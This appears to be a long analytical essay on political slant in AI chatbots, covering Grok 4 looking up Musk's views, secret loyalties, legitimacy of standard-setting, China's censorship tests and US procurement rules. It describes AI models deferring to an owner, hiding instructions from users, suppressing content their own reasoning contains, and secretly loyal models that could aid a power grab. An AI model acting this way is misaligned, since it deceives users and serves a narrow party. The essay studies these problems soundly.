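Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison recorded it searching X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Hamas and Gaza. It also looked up Musk's views when asked about American immigration policy, but not when asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*.

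Grok's system prompt contained no instruction to do this. xAI said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, knew that xAI had made it, and so looked for what the company or Musk had said. On 15 July xAI announced a fix, a new instruction to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Researchers worry about secret loyalties, in which somebody deliberately trains a model to advance the interests of one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. Tom Davidson and colleagues warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that secretly loyal models could act much like human spies and help a small group seize power. A slanted answer about immigration is much less serious, but it also depends on users not knowing whose interests the model serves.

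Grok 4's habit was not a secret loyalty, because users could see the searches and, if xAI is right, nobody had intended it. But it shows that reading the system prompt isn't enough to rule out loyalty to an owner. A loyalty added in training could be much harder to find. In Minder and colleagues' experiments on narrowly trained models, an AI agent that could only question the models was much worse at identifying the aim of the training than one that could compare their internal states. There was no reason to hide anything in those models, whereas someone building a secret loyalty would try to leave fewer traces.

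Outsiders can still run simple checks, such as asking a model to criticise its owner and then a rival, or to assess the same policy presented first as the owner's idea and then as someone else's. OpenAI's Model Spec covers the first of these requests. The model should write a critique of OpenAI when a user asks for one, and refusing because OpenAI created it is a violation. These checks would not expose a loyalty that affected the model's behaviour only in rare circumstances.

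### What disclosure changes

A disclosed slant still favours one side, so it is still political steering. But disclosure may change whether users have reason to object, because people who know about a slant can allow for it, check other sources or switch to another product. Users do seem to respond to such information. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning of political bias made ChatGPT's corrections less persuasive. The warning didn't make the corrections any less accurate, so a general warning can also lead people to dismiss true information.

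A company can also publish a slant without most users learning of it. Grok's prompts were on GitHub, but someone reading its replies on X would have had to know that to find them. The July prompt that told Grok to treat the media's subjective views as biased also said, according to Willison, "No need to repeat this to the user", so users would not hear about the instruction from Grok. Even a careful reader of the prompt could hardly have predicted how it would change Grok's answers on taxes or abortion.

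Published prompts also don't show how a model was trained. Czopek reports that Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training Grok. The replies included false claims, such as that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. The request was public, but the prompts on GitHub could not show which replies, if any, xAI used.

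Not every announcement about a model's politics is a disclosure. Musk has called Grok politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", while advertising it as the alternative to "woke" competitors. A customer who believes this will think the other chatbots are slanted and Grok is not. A real disclosure would have to be a statement the company's critics could agree with, for example that the assistant favours conservative positions on economic policy.

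Ball and Hackemann recommend that companies release their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. But they add that even complete information does little good if people have no other model to choose. When there are many competitors, a clearly labeled chatbot is much like a newspaper that supports a party. If a government permits only one chatbot, people can learn its political slant from the label but can't switch to another. A company that discloses the slant isn't deceiving users about it, but disclosure doesn't make the chatbot's false answers true.

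### The four test cases

OpenAI publishes its rule against bomb-making instructions, and the motive is easy to defend. But the rule fails any test that requires user control, because neither users nor operators can switch it off, and it would be useless if they could. It is therefore reasonable to require user control over political opinions but not over every restriction, and deciding which restrictions to exempt again means judging harm.

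The climate correction shows that a bad motive alone doesn't make a change count as steering. Suppose a company that sells solar panels trains its model to correct climate denial only because this helps sales. The correction is as accurate as one from a disinterested company. Learning about the motive would be a good reason to check the model's other answers, especially those about solar panels. Under OpenAI's rules, a user can also override the default, for instance by asking for a debate speech that denies human-caused warming, so the user stays in control and no one is misinformed.

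The Tiananmen refusal falls under Ball and Hackemann's first condition because it denies people access to information about what their government did. Disclosure makes the refusal somewhat less bad. If a model replied, "The law here doesn't allow me to discuss this", users would at least know that there was something to look up, which they might not realize if it changed the subject. But they still wouldn't get an account of the killings. The refusal is also indefensible even if the official who ordered it sincerely believes that it keeps the country stable.

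In the immigration case, the verdict depends heavily on disclosure. If a general-purpose assistant argues for one party's policy without disclosing that its developer wanted it to, users have good reason to feel deceived, even if every fact in the answer is correct. If the party runs the chatbot under its own name, users should expect the party's view. The developer has made the same change to the model both times, and the answers may be identical.

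## Who has the right to decide what a model may say

Few people would deny a political party the right to decide what a chatbot under its own name argues. It is less clear who has that right over a general-purpose assistant used by people of every political view. A sceptic may say the question is meaningless, because "acceptable output" only means whatever the person in charge accepts.

That is one of three positions people take:

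- The decider's say settles it. If the person in charge of the model accepts an answer, the answer is acceptable.
- A fair procedure settles it. An answer is acceptable if it follows a standard that the people affected had a proper part in choosing.
- Some standards bind whoever decides. An owner, a parliament or a majority can get the standard wrong, because people are owed certain things however the vote goes.

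### The owner's word

The sceptic's claim is nearly true as a description of training, since whoever labels the answers decides which one is rewarded. But it has odd consequences as a claim about what is right, because a developer could then never choose a bad standard, only fail to make its model follow one. When Grok said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, its answer would have become unacceptable as soon as Elon Musk objected to it, whatever the studies had found.

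It is also unclear who has the right to decide. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. A system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense, for example by manipulating users to serve the developer's goals. Under this definition, the developer's approval isn't enough to make a system aligned, because the developer is one of the parties that could gain. What counts as disproportionate is open to dispute, but the other parties can take part in that dispute.

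*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about organisations. A system that perfectly follows its operator's intentions can still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. The paper's example is a recommendation engine that keeps users scrolling, as its operator intends, but undermines what the users care about.

The same objection applies to governments. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that governing a territory doesn't by itself give anyone the right to determine how people there use AI. Some practices are oppressive even when most of a society supports them, and Gabriel thinks developers may need to build in limits against them.

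It matters who has authority over a model. When xAI blamed an employee for Grok's remarks about South Africa, it relied on a real difference between people who may change the prompt and people who may not. An owner's authority can also be a good reason for others not to interfere. But a newspaper owner's right to print a slanted front page doesn't make the page less slanted, and readers can still say that it is.

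### Fair principles for people who disagree

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, thinks developers should look for principles that people could regard as fair while continuing to disagree about morality, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into their models. Each of the main Western moral theories has implications that most people find hard to accept, or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who found the true theory probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building a model on one doctrine would therefore impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel considers three ways of finding fair principles.

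One approach is to look for principles that people already share, perhaps for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate, since they can be justified within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the widely supported rights, those against being harmed, cover few situations, and rights to goods such as health care, which give more guidance, have less support. People can also agree on the name of a principle and disagree about what it means. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but differed about what the principles meant and whom they applied to. The largest share of the documents came from companies.

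Another way is to ask what people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's thought experiment in which nobody knows their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects them to choose safety, probably some human control, and perhaps special concern for the worst-off. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help their group. Those who didn't know whether they would be well or badly placed in the group were more likely to choose helping the worst-off first, and their political preferences did not adequately explain the choice.

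The veil doesn't guarantee a balanced model, though. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that the economist John Harsanyi used a similar device and reached a different result from Rawls. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and picks whatever produces the highest average outcome. Suppose a partisan assistant is worth 9 points to the 70% of people who share its politics and 2 points to the other 30%, while a balanced one is worth 6.5 to everybody. The partisan assistant has the higher average, at 6.9. A chooser who worries most about ending up among the 30% would pick the balanced one. Both choosers are impartial, but they disagree because they treat risk differently.

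Gabriel's remaining option is to vote, after public discussion. A vote can add something that a good argument can't. An argument may show that a principle is justified, but a vote shows that people have actually endorsed it, which can make it binding on them and give it legitimacy. Voting has its own difficulties, which Gabriel traces back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose three voters must decide how a model should answer a neutral question about immigration:

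| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Argue for more | Give both sides | Decline to answer |
| Ben | Give both sides | Decline to answer | Argue for more |
| Cal | Decline to answer | Argue for more | Give both sides |

Two of the three voters prefer arguing for more immigration to giving both sides, two prefer giving both sides to declining, and two prefer declining to arguing for more. Every option loses to another, so the order of the votes decides the winner, even though all three voters have an equal vote each time. If the chair starts with "give both sides" against "decline", "give both sides" wins but then loses to "argue for more", and the model becomes partisan. If the chair starts with "argue for more" against "decline", "decline" wins but then loses to "give both sides", and the model ends up balanced.

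Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop the idea of fair process further. They criticise two popular goals for alignment, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both are incomplete, since neither gives a way to handle cases where several people have claims on the same system. They also think both have the wrong kind of justification, because they ignore the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. They propose aligning a model with principles produced by a fair process, which people with different values could accept as a reason for the result.

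When a user complains that an assistant is slanted, the developer therefore has to give a reason that the user could accept without first changing their political views. It isn't enough to say that the developer intended the behavior or that its ethicists think it is right. But even a fair process for choosing principles can't guarantee that the model will follow them. No such process would have prevented Olmo 3's increase in sycophantic agreement, for example.

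### Experts, the public and coerced users

Steingrüber and Baum ask why the public should choose the standard at all, when moral philosophers or other experts might choose a better one. Their answer begins with what they call a justificatory gap. Reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter, how much they matter, and even whether there is a single right answer about how a model ought to behave. A developer therefore can't prove that its rules are correct, and anyone who lives under them can ask why it chose these rules and not others. Democratic approaches are meant to fill the gap with a political justification based on the affected people having had a say.

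One argument for the public is that it may choose better. Condorcet showed that if each of $n$ voters (an odd number) independently has a chance $p$ of being right about a yes-or-no question, the chance that the majority is right is

$$
P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}
$$

where $k$ is the number of voters who are right. With $p = 0.6$, three voters get the answer right about 65% of the time and 101 voters about 98% of the time. With $p = 0.4$, 101 voters are right only about 2% of the time, so a large electorate magnifies error as readily as knowledge. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters almost never meet these conditions, although weaker versions of the theorem exist. Experts could also hold a vote among themselves and claim the same benefit. The theorem assumes that there is a right answer to find, too, which fits badly with the uncertainty that made a vote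 attractive in the first place. And censorship undermines independence directly, because people who have all heard the same false account will make the same mistake.

The other argument is that a model's rules can coerce people. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user because of its developer's values, so the developer restricts what the user can do. Whether this is coercion depends on the user's alternatives. A user who can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. But if everyone has to shop through that one assistant, the user is no longer free to buy meat without great trouble.

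To prefer the public over experts on these grounds, someone would have to show four things:

1. A model's rules really can coerce its users.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic decision would justify it.
4. Experts have no other way to prevent or justify it.

Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all of these. A democratic procedure rests on values such as equality and inclusion, which some of the people affected may reject, so it needs its own justification. What everyone can agree on may also be too little to regulate a model. Experts could prevent coercion by ensuring that several differently aligned models are available. They could also follow a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, which scores each option under several moral theories and weights the scores by how likely each theory is to be right. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture, at least for some uses,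 in which experts and the public both contribute and institutions guard against a monopoly or models that are too alike.

Their analysis suits refusals better than slanted answers. An assistant that won't write a leaflet stops its user from doing something, at least until the user finds another assistant. That isn't true of an assistant that gives only one party's case on immigration without saying so, and the objection to it is closer to the objection to deception. Being able to switch assistants doesn't help users who haven't noticed the slant.

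The justificatory gap is also wider for some questions than for others. Steingrüber and Baum allow that people may be fairly sure of some moral claims but unsure of most. Almost everyone is sure, without a vote, that a model shouldn't help a stranger build a bomb.

### A rule to accept from an opponent

A builder can test a rule without holding a vote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a way to do this while discussing machines far more powerful than today's chatbots. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) suggested that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, where those wishes agreed. Critics asked what would happen if terrorists built such a machine first.

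Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda programmers are skilled enough to build the machine and cautious enough to fear that their own beliefs contain mistakes. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was building one. "Implement the Qur'an" is useless, because he would never take that advice. They need advice that he could accept, and the best argument for it is that he would want them to follow it too. Yudkowsky likewise asks himself what advice he "would give to terrorists", and follows that advice himself.

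He thinks both sides would arrive at similar advice. Neither should trust its present opinions too far, and each should take everyone's wishes into account, because neither could persuade the other to count only one side's. He rejects for the same reason the claim of a character called Dennis, who thinks it fair that he should own the world. People who recommend a rule can't name themselves in it, and nobody else has a reason to recommend that Dennis own the world.

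In a political version, a conservative developer asks what rule a progressive competitor should follow. "Train the model to argue for the correct immigration policy" would work poorly, because the competitor will have different ideas about which policy is correct. "Give the main arguments on each side when the question is neutral" works much better. This resembles swapping the party names in an instruction to check that the wording is symmetrical, but the developer also has to accept the consequences of the rule.

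Yudkowsky admits the argument's main limit, which is that it works only on builders who fear they might be wrong. He excludes those who just want to take over the world. Several rules can also pass the test. A developer who dislikes controversy might be happy for every model to refuse political questions. A censor might sincerely accept the rule "each government decides what models may say about its own history", and not mind if foreign governments followed it. That rule looks fair between governments but very different to a citizen whose relatives the government killed, so the test has to include the people who would live under a rule as well as those who would enforce it.

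Yudkowsky's appeal to what people would want if they knew more is also dangerous, because a developer could defend any slant by saying that better-informed users would agree with it. Yudkowsky himself warns against this. He writes that in ordinary life, if people have heard the argument and still disagree, their disagreement should be accepted, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following people's deeper wishes while they protest.

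### What happened when companies asked the public

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked people what standards they want. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project on a method called Collective Constitutional AI. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as one in which participants propose principles and then vote on a selection of other people's. About 1,000 American adults took part, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes.

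Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of this public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and it emphasized objectivity and impartiality more. The model trained on it showed less social bias across nine categories, such as age and disability, than a model trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did about equally well in language and mathematics. Asking the public may have made the standard more legitimate, but the two models' measured political leanings were similar.

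OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways of collecting public input. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* reports that most of the teams aimed to produce general principles for a model to follow. It criticises this approach because it is often unclear whether an answer upholds a principle, and because a list of principles doesn't say what to do when two of them conflict. Nearly everyone would vote for "be fair" and "be accurate", but people would still disagree about which accurate facts a fair answer to the immigration question should include.

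In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge possible answers to contentious requests, then compared their judgements with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with. Judging specific answers avoids some of the vagueness of principles. But OpenAI chose the requests and decided which suggestions to adopt, so the participants had only an advisory role.

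Even a sincere company has to turn thousands of remarks into a short list, and it can lose or change their meaning in the process. In an example from Bell and colleagues, a user tells a chatbot, in nonsense words, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" A rater preferred the longer of two polite replies. Someone who saw only the rating might conclude that people like detail, but the rater explained in writing that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive.

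Their own method therefore uses people's reasons as well as their choices. A language model rewrites each person's comments as general principles, a program groups similar ones, the language model summarises each group, and the program selects the final list. For people's general statements about AI, the grouping is meant to keep minority opinions from disappearing. Survey participants strongly preferred the result to a constitution inferred from ratings alone. But the language model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose slant could affect the public's words before anyone votes on them. A cautious organiser would let the participants check the final wording.

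### Legitimacy as distinct from alignment

Several writers now treat legitimacy as a separate goal that better training can't achieve. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that alignment concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives safely, while legitimacy concerns what gives anyone the right to set those objectives. The public could still refuse to accept the authority of a perfectly benevolent AI. Abiri's precedent is social media, which let far more people publish but still provoked a revolt against the few companies that made the rules.

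Meta set up an Oversight Board that hears appeals and publishes reasoned decisions. Abiri argues that such a body can make moderation less arbitrary but can't explain why Meta should have so much power over public speech. By the same reasoning, a company can write an excellent constitution for its model and still lack what Abiri calls public authorship. He proposes making important rules in institutions that people already recognise, explaining them in terms that people find credible, and giving users an impartial place to challenge them.

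*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes building legal rules and principles into the standards that models follow, so that those standards gain legitimacy from the law. It points out that democratic lawmaking is, at least in principle, open to public participation, while alignment techniques are not, with few exceptions that include Anthropic's experiment. The proposal depends on the quality of the legislature, which is a serious weakness where governments use the law to control what models say about politics.

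Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief among the governed that power is exercised rightfully. Surveys can measure that belief, but a government can also produce it by controlling what people read. A censor whom most citizens trust has legitimacy in this sense and may still have no right to censor. Where people use AI to exercise power over others, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls for standards that are fair as well as legitimate, and it bases fairness on what people could agree to impartially.

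Legitimacy can't replace the earlier tests. Suppose a country holds a free and well-informed vote on how its public AI assistant should answer questions about immigration, and 60% choose to have it argue for the governing party's policy. The procedure is fair, but this is still political steering because the assistant favours one side of a political dispute. Neuman makes the same point about justice, arguing that a discriminatory policy would not become just because a population strongly supported it.

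A defender of fair procedure could reply that no fair process would produce such a result, but then the process is being judged partly by its result. A better reply is that the vote damages the conditions for the next one. Voters who rely on the assistant will hear less of the opposition's case, so a later majority for the same policy will mean less. Anyone who values the procedure therefore has a reason to stop majorities from restricting some things, including citizens' access to the other side's arguments. This gives the third position some support that doesn't depend on a particular moral theory.

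The second case is already familiar. Nobody elected Anthropic or OpenAI, and both companies train their models to treat opposing political views alike. Even if they have too much power, it doesn't follow that they have used it to favour a party. Whether a model is even-handed depends on its answers, not on who chose that goal. But a company that adopted balance on its own authority can also drop it, perhaps after a change of owner, and users would have no formal way to object.

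Legitimacy is therefore an additional test. After a judge has used truth and equal treatment to help decide whether a change favours one side, legitimacy helps decide what should follow, such as whether users have a duty to put up with the standard, whether they can demand a vote or an appeal, and how far they should trust the same people with the next decision. It matters most when the other tests can't settle a question. Accuracy can't determine how many viewpoints an answer should include or how readily a model should volunteer a correction, so it is reasonable to ask who chose and whether anyone else had a say.

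### The four test cases

Nearly any fair procedure would require models to refuse to give bomb-making instructions. People behind a veil of ignorance would want this rule, and so would a developer deciding how an enemy's model should behave. Because the justification is so widely shared, a company doesn't need a public vote before training its model to refuse. Legitimacy matters more in borderline cases, such as how much chemistry a model may teach.

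In the climate case, if a majority voted to have the model deny human responsibility for warming, the model would still be wrong, because a vote doesn't change what is warming the planet. Experts have their strongest claim to decide what the model says in this case, because evidence supplies most of the justification. The public can still reasonably decide whether the model should interrupt a conversation about something else to correct a passing remark about climate.

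A model's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen killings is the clearest objection to the view that whoever is in charge may decide what a model says. The government in charge accepts the refusal, and that is what critics complain about. A referendum wouldn't justify the refusal either, because people who have never been able to learn about the killings can't give informed consent to silence about them, and a majority who did know would have no good claim to keep the facts from everyone else.

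In the immigration case, the owner of a general-purpose assistant may have a legal right to make it argue for one party's policy. If users approved this in a fair vote, they would have less reason to complain that they weren't consulted. But someone who asked the model a neutral question would still get one party's answer.

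## Governments that set the standard: China and the United States

A company that slants its own model usually has competitors that don't, but a government can set one standard for many companies. China set a standard in 2023 for chatbots open to the public, and calls it a safety standard. In 2025, the United States set one for the models that federal agencies buy, which it describes as a standard of truth-seeking and neutrality.

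### China's rules and tests

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The official list of these values includes democracy, freedom and equality, so readers can tell little from the phrase alone about what the rule forbids.

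Much of the document would be unremarkable in any country. It forbids discrimination and the promotion of terrorism, protects privacy, and tells companies to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. A developer who followed only the instruction about data would include accounts of the Tiananmen killings, which a developer worried about the nation's image would leave out. In practice, the rules have led China's most popular chatbots to decline questions about the Tiananmen protests, according to Euronews (2024).

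Chinese law requires a service that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment before launch. If the provider later finds that its model has produced illegal content, it must stop the output, report it and correct the model, for instance through "model optimization training". The law therefore treats retraining as a way to enforce the state's list of forbidden content.

The detailed tests are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba were among the organisations that drafted it. It lists 31 safety risks and recommends that each company prepare at least the following:

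| Material | Minimum | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | Checks that the model declines them |
| Questions not to refuse | 500 | Checks that the model answers on subjects such as China's political system, image and history |
| Keywords | 10,000 | Filters text; the company updates the list every week |

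Earlier reports gave much larger numbers. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 account in which the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse to answer. About half of the prompts it must refuse are about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

The standard's first category of risk, violations of core socialist values, includes subversion and harm to the national image alongside terrorism, violence and pornography. Refusing to explain bomb-making and refusing to discuss Tiananmen can therefore count towards the same safety score, and a foreign customer who saw only the score could not tell which kinds of request the model had refused.

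To pass, a model must not refuse certain questions, so the company has to teach it an acceptable way to talk about the political system and "heroic martyrs". In Ball and Hackemann's terms, this goes beyond censorship and makes manipulation possible.

The 90% pass mark is more lenient than it seems. The standard calls for at least 50 questions on each of the eight risks in the first category, or 400 out of 2,000. If inspectors used exactly that bank, a model could get half of the 400 wrong and still pass, provided it made no other mistakes. The regulator's own attention to politics is probably a stronger pressure than the pass mark. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote a Carnegie Endowment account of special teams that audit models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions.

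ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* points out that the standard is only "recommended" and has no legal force of its own. But companies need the regulator's approval to launch, and *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, describes the tests as part of the approval process. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered.

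### What Chinese models do with political questions

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and BaiChuan about 60%, while the non-Chinese models refused between 0% and 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

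These failures could come from weaker technology or from Chinese training text, since decades of censorship have removed material from it. Pan and Xu tested both explanations. Switching the questions to English changed refusal rates much less than switching from a Chinese-made model to a foreign one, and the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, whose tested version came out before the 2023 rules took effect, refused only 10% of the time. Pan and Xu warn that these results don't prove the rules caused the refusals, and that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its low refusal rate.

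DeepSeek's R1 model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara compared the reasoning with the answers. On nearly all of the 99 most heavily censored topics, the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords. A gap in the training data can't explain why the answer leaves out information that the model has just written down.

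In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as American models did. The test used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Even so, the narratives appeared in a fairly small share of the answers. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, in one data set, DeepSeek V3.1 followed them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

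CAISI has an interest in the result. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. American officials also chose which narratives to look for, and the published summary gives no comparable count of American official narratives. CAISI's later evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, uses a broader measure, the average share of Communist Party talking points that the model agrees with. This was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. A model can agree with a government and be right, so a high score on this measure is weaker evidence of falsehood than a high count of misleading claims. Still, Pan and Xu's university study found a similar gap by a different method, so CAISI's finding is hard to dismiss as mere rivalry.

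The effects extend beyond questions about China. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries (counting Taiwan). Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On sensitive topics, Kimi replaced discussion of the country in question with official Chinese positions in about a third of its English answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. Across the ten most affected topics, the four models did this in an average of 24% of answers in English and 59% in Mandarin.

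The exact percentages are uncertain because CEIAS used another AI model, Claude, to grade the answers, asked each question once per language, and reached the models through an intermediary that may add its own instructions. But the pattern is a problem for the test that swaps one country's name for another. The trigger in this experiment was the topic rather than the country, so a model could treat Estonia and China alike, and pass the test, by reciting Beijing's views about both.

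### R1 1776, the same method with the opposite aim

DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough computing power can retrain it. In 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a retrained version called *R1 1776*, after the year of the Declaration of Independence. Perplexity said it retrained the model to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship.

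*R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in locally run copies of R1, reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model to answer. A censor could follow the same steps by listing sensitive topics, gathering questions about them, writing the answers it wants, and retraining the model. Perplexity found that its retrained model, R1 1776, did about as well as R1 at mathematics and reasoning.

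The answers differ, and people can check some of them against evidence. Whether an account of the Tiananmen killings is true doesn't depend on who paid for the training. But Perplexity's published test, with more than 1,000 examples, measured how often the model evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised reply. A model that answered every question with the US State Department's position could pass it. Perplexity also hasn't disclosed exactly where it found its "factual" answers, as The Decoder notes, so outsiders can't easily check them for slant.

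eWeek reports one comparison in which both models were asked about Taiwan and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. R1's answer repeated China's claim to the island, while R1 1776's covered the financial risks, including Chinese retaliation against American firms. The second answer is better for an investor of any politics because it addresses the question.

The retraining was also incomplete. The China Media Project (2025) tested the free version of R1 1776 and found more nuance in English but little change in Chinese. Its Chinese answer about Taiwan still described the island as "an inalienable part of China since ancient times". The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* likewise found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the state's guidance.

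Putting such guidance into a model may not take much text. Fortune (2026) reports that after researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 items, the model described China as democratic, while the original had called it an autocracy. Any developer who trains a model on Chinese text from the web may give it some of the same slant, even without a government order.

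### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an executive order that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance on the order in December.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) defines truth-seeking as answering factual questions truthfully, prioritizing historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admitting uncertainty when evidence is incomplete. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

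These principles combine several of the tests that philosophers and developers have proposed. The first is about truth. The second is mainly about the developer's aims, because it applies to what is done "intentionally". It also makes an exception for judgments that users can find out about, which gives developers a reason to disclose them. A developer would break the second principle if it trained a model to argue for one party's immigration policy in reply to a neutral question and hid the fact. If the same slant came from pretraining and nobody had noticed it, the developer would not have broken that principle.

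To win a contract, a vendor has to supply its usage policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, guides for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for system prompts, the categories of output the vendor filters, and the results of bias tests such as paired political requests. The agency should avoid demanding the model's weights. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

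The guidance exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. Agencies also don't have to apply it to free open-source models. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and by May the Department of Energy (2026) had issued instructions for its own contracts. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

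The list of possible disclosures includes any change a vendor made to comply with a regulation "from a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". That plainly covers China's rules and, read literally, those of American states too. On the day OMB issued its guidance, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in it he objects in particular to laws that would make models alter truthful output. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* describes the White House's wider aim as a single national policy.

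Whether a state law alters truthful output can itself be a political question. Suppose a state requires an employer's AI system to recommend men and women for interview at similar rates, and the vendor adjusts the system's scores to comply. An opponent could say that the law makes the system give false answers about who is best qualified. A supporter could answer that the original scores reflected past discrimination, so the adjustment makes them more accurate. The principle of truth-seeking supports whichever side is right about the scores, but a judge couldn't use it to determine which side that is. A president also can't repeal a state law by order. Congress would have to override it, or a court strike it down.

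### The case for the order and the case against it

Supporters can argue that the government is only setting terms as a customer. It has to choose some model, and employees and citizens of both parties will depend on the choice. The order, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), states that federal officials should be reluctant to regulate how AI models work when they are sold to private customers. The order's main example of the problem is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings, which was inaccurate whatever one thinks of the motive.

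The principles also require much of what developers already promise. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, notes that Anthropic began training for political balance in early 2024, more than a year before the order. A company that trains its model to be accurate and balanced faces little risk from a contract that requires both, provided officials interpret it fairly.

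Critics doubt that they will. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that distort AI, and Trump spoke of "woke Marxist lunacy" at the signing. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, complains in *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order* that the administration calls anything it dislikes woke. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal research institute, predicts that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

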